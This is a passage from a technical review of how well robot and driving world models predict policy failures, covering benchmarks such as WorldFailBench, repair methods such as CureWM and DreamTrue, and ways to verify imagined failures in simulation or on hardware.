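On LIBERO, several of the same models made the opposite mistake and exaggerated failure. One task begins with grasping a can of soup. Three policies actually failed at that step in 18, 36 and 26 per cent of attempts, but the world model DreamDojo showed them failing in 100, 100 and 98 per cent. In another task, changing a book's angle from 40 to 50 degrees lowered a policy's actual success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, but three world models showed it failing every time at both angles. Across LIBERO, no model got the direction of a change right in more than 17.5 per cent of cases, and Ctrl-World's scores ranged from zero to 17.5 per cent.

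DreamDojo is also the model that *MiraBench* found to be optimistic, so optimism is not a fixed property of a model and seems to depend partly on how the test is run. In closed loop, if the video blurs the gripper at the moment of contact, the policy may hesitate or grasp at the wrong place, and the errors build up until the attempt fails. In open loop, the recorded actions continue whatever the video shows, and a model trained mostly on successful examples of such movements will tend to show them succeeding.

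The earlier results fit this pattern fairly well. Ctrl-World, WorldGym and DeepMind's Veo simulator all underestimated success rates when ordinary policies ran in closed loop. Replayed actions produced too many successes, both in Seo and colleagues' robot tests and in the short clips that *VLAW* used. Exceptions include Wang and colleagues' small models, which slightly overestimated success in closed loop on three tasks. Because steering currently works in open loop, its starting videos probably leave out real failures more often than they show false ones, though both occur.

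The real-robot part of *WorldFailBench* used a G1 humanoid that swept up rubbish and put clothes in a basket, with four policy versions for each task. Ctrl-World's average error in failure types was 10.8 points, and its stage error was 0.616, compared with 0.337 for A2World, the best model on that measure. The benchmark had no second real run for comparison, so some of these errors may be ordinary variation between attempts. The best model also changed with the task. A2World was the best at tracking which policy version failed at which stage of sweeping, with a correlation of 0.467, but its correlation for clothes was only 0.055.

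### Repairing optimism with executed failures

If the trouble is that the data never show a hit and a miss from the same start, the obvious remedy is to record some. CureWM, the method in *World Models Dream of Success*, does this as follows:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment to intervene, such as the approach or the release.
2. Leave the earlier actions alone and alter the later ones, at several strengths.
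3. Execute each altered sequence in a simulator or on the robot, and record whether it fails.
4. Train the world model further on the failures, the altered sequences that still succeeded, and the original data.

The team's main test used Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and rates the task's likelihood of success from 0 to 1. Before the repair, it rated 80 per cent of the failing LIBERO sequences above 0.5. Afterwards the figure was 30 to 43 per cent, depending on the training run.

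But a model can become less optimistic without becoming any better at telling good actions from bad. A smaller experiment compared two sources of failures, with equal numbers of failures and equal training:

| Training data | Failing actions with a value above 0.5 | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
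| With new failures by the policy | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Adding the policy's own failures cut optimism by 12 points, mostly by lowering the model's value estimates for all actions. The altered demonstrations lowered the estimates for failing actions and barely changed those for successful ones. Xu and colleagues are cautious about explaining this difference, since the two sets of failures also differ in type and timing.

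LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, gives a more extreme example. The repaired model rated 97.5 per cent of failing actions at or below 0.5, but it also rated 99.4 per cent of successful ones that low. Its ratings had been just as low before the repair, and its ranking of actions was no better than chance. A stress test built on such a model would have very high recall but would be useless, because it would also flag almost every successful action as a failure.

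The team also tried the repair on Ctrl-World with a real Franka arm that picked up and placed a cup. To decide whether a predicted ending looked like a success, they compressed it and compared it with recorded images of a successful and a failed ending:

$$s(a) = d\big(\hat z(a), z_{\text{fail}}\big) - d\big(\hat z(a), z_{\text{success}}\big).$$

Here $\hat z(a)$ is the predicted ending for the action sequence $a$, and $d$ is the distance between compressed images. A positive score means that the prediction is closer to the success. After the team adapted Ctrl-World to the new scene using only successes, 65 of 71 real failures got a positive score. In two later tests on demonstrations kept out of training, 27 of 30 failures got a positive score without the repair, and 10 of 30 did with it.

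The distance score probably overstates how often the models show failing actions as successes. Three outside raters watched predicted videos for 15 failing actions without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 8 of the unrepaired model's videos to be successes, compared with 13 by the distance score, and none of the repaired model's, compared with 6. So the raters also saw a large improvement after the repair.

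The repair also did not reliably carry over to other failures. Training on cup failures did not clearly help with picking up a cube, and in the simulator, repairing some kinds of mistake helped unevenly with others. A tester who wants to find spills should therefore record spills for training rather than rely on recordings of dropped cups.

### Learning from visible errors

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids spending robot time on executing failures by penalising videos that are visibly wrong. It changes where a recorded movement ends, generates the result with its world model, and scores the video with a VLM trained on human labels of generated videos. If an object rises after the gripper missed it, the video is wrong whatever would really have happened, so nobody needs to execute the action. Reinforcement learning then makes such videos less common.

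On 160 altered movements, this training reduced the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48 to 6 per cent. Three people judged the videos without knowing which model had made them, and the majority verdict counted. They judged whether the interactions looked plausible, not whether the outcomes were correct, so a video in which the beans stay in the bag could pass even if they would really have spilled.

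A separate test did compare outcomes. Four policies made 240 attempts in RoboTwin, and DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each generated video from the recorded actions:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Real failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Real successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |

DreamTrue shows slightly fewer false failures, so its improvement doesn't come just from predicting failure more often. But the table compares two different world models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training on altered movements. DreamTrue also has more accurate camera calibration and represents actions differently, and either could explain part of the gap. Running the same test on DreamTrue without the extra training would show how much that training contributes.

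Ctrl-World's success rates have a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones here, compared with 0.173 in *WorldFailBench*, although both tests use RoboTwin. The correlation is higher partly because it pools 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, so correctly predicting which tasks are easier also raises it. Replaying actions helps too, because the policy never has to react to a flawed image. Since steering also uses fixed actions, this test is closer than *WorldFailBench* to Seo and colleagues' use of Ctrl-World.

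### Searching for the world model's own weak spots

A world model can be accurate on average and still go badly wrong in particular situations. Shi and colleagues search for these situations with a program called BasinLens, which runs both the world model and the real simulator from a valid starting state and measures the error. It then changes one property of the worst cases so far, such as the robot's starting position, and also tries distant states that a statistical model of the errors identifies as promising.

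On a block-pushing task with 12,016 possible starting states, BasinLens reached a fixed level of error within 64 tries in 54.7 per cent of runs, compared with 40.6 per cent for a standard optimiser and 10.9 per cent for random search. BasinLens and the standard optimiser were both clearly better than random search, but BasinLens's lead over the standard optimiser on this measure could be due to chance.

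Some of the errors matter a great deal to anyone relying on the forecast. In a world of two connected rooms, changing only the starting position raised the error in the predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels. In another model, the predicted agent failed to pass through an opening in a wall. These were all small research models, so the exact rates don't carry over to Vista or Ctrl-World. The search did better than random sampling mainly in scenes with several different interacting properties, and a table with a gripper, a bag and a container is probably such a scene.

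*BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) shows that deliberate, imperceptible changes to the input image can also badly degrade the generated video.

### What this means for a steered search

In the RoboTwin replays, Ctrl-World's ordinary videos showed 26 of 144 real failures as successes. A search could probably recover some of these failures, because the model may still be able to show them in other videos. The replays don't show how many of the 26 the model can generate at all, which limits how many a search could recover. It may be unable to generate some of them, since steering in the Vista experiments could not make the version without collision training produce a convincing crash.

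The 13 false failures are a bigger problem. The search keeps the video with the highest failure score, so it is unlikely to remove an invented failure and has ten rounds in which to find a new one. On those tasks, a steered Ctrl-World would therefore wrongly flag at least about one in seven successful actions. Few of those successes can be put down to luck, because a simulator gives nearly the same result each time it runs the same actions from the same start.

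Showing the wrong type or stage of failure matters more for some uses than for others. Seo and colleagues' training weights depend only on whether a demonstration is judged risky. If the video shows the bag tipping on landing when it would really have slipped from the gripper, the weight is still right. But an engineer who used the same video to decide what to fix would work on the landing instead of the grip.

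A higher VLM score cannot correct the physics. If Ctrl-World has learned to make bags land too softly, every round of the search repeats that error. The search may still find a spill another way, such as a bag that leans over for no reason, but the video would then show a real danger with the wrong cause.

### Checking a failure outside the world model

The most direct check is to execute the actions, as CureWM does for its training data. A tester saves the starting image, the actions and the steered video, then runs the same actions from the same start in a simulator or on the robot.

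Running a simulator takes little effort, and it can vary properties the camera can't see. For the coffee bag, it can repeat the drop with the bag a quarter full, half full and full, and with slightly different friction. If hundreds of these runs produce no spill, the imagined spill is doubtful. Simulators handle soft bags and loose beans poorly, so this check works better for blocks, cups and cars.

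A fair hardware test has to include actions that the search didn't flag, or it can reveal false alarms but not missed failures. A tester might take 30 flagged and 30 unflagged actions, run each five times in random order, and have someone who doesn't know which were flagged grade the results. At 14.8 attempts an hour, those 300 attempts would take about 20 hours. The search is finding real risk if the flagged actions fail much more often than the unflagged ones, but not if both groups fail equally often.

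A test that uses a graded series of actions is harder for a world model to pass by luck. The tester could release the bag from 5, 10, 20 and 30 centimetres and compare how the spill rate rises in reality and in ordinary rollouts. CureWM similarly keeps a type of alteration in its own data only if stronger versions produce failures at least as often as weaker ones. If a world model predicts the same spill rate at every height, its predictions depend on the scene and not on the action.

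Testers can't repeat a motorway collision 20 times, so a driving test needs indirect checks. One is to measure the other car's movement in the generated video. If the car stops from 15 metres per second in one second, it is braking at 15 metres per second squared, about one and a half times gravity. Ordinary tyres on a dry road can brake a car at about two-thirds of that rate, so the tester can reject the video without a simulator. If the movement is possible, the tester can replay it in a simulator and let the driving policy react.

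None of these checks finds failures that nobody has thought of, and the best source of those is real incidents. After a robot spills something or a car has a near miss, the tester can feed the recorded start and actions into the world model, first with random noise and then with steering. If repeated searches can't reproduce what happened, the model probably can't generate that kind of event, and tests that find no failures in similar situations deserve little trust.
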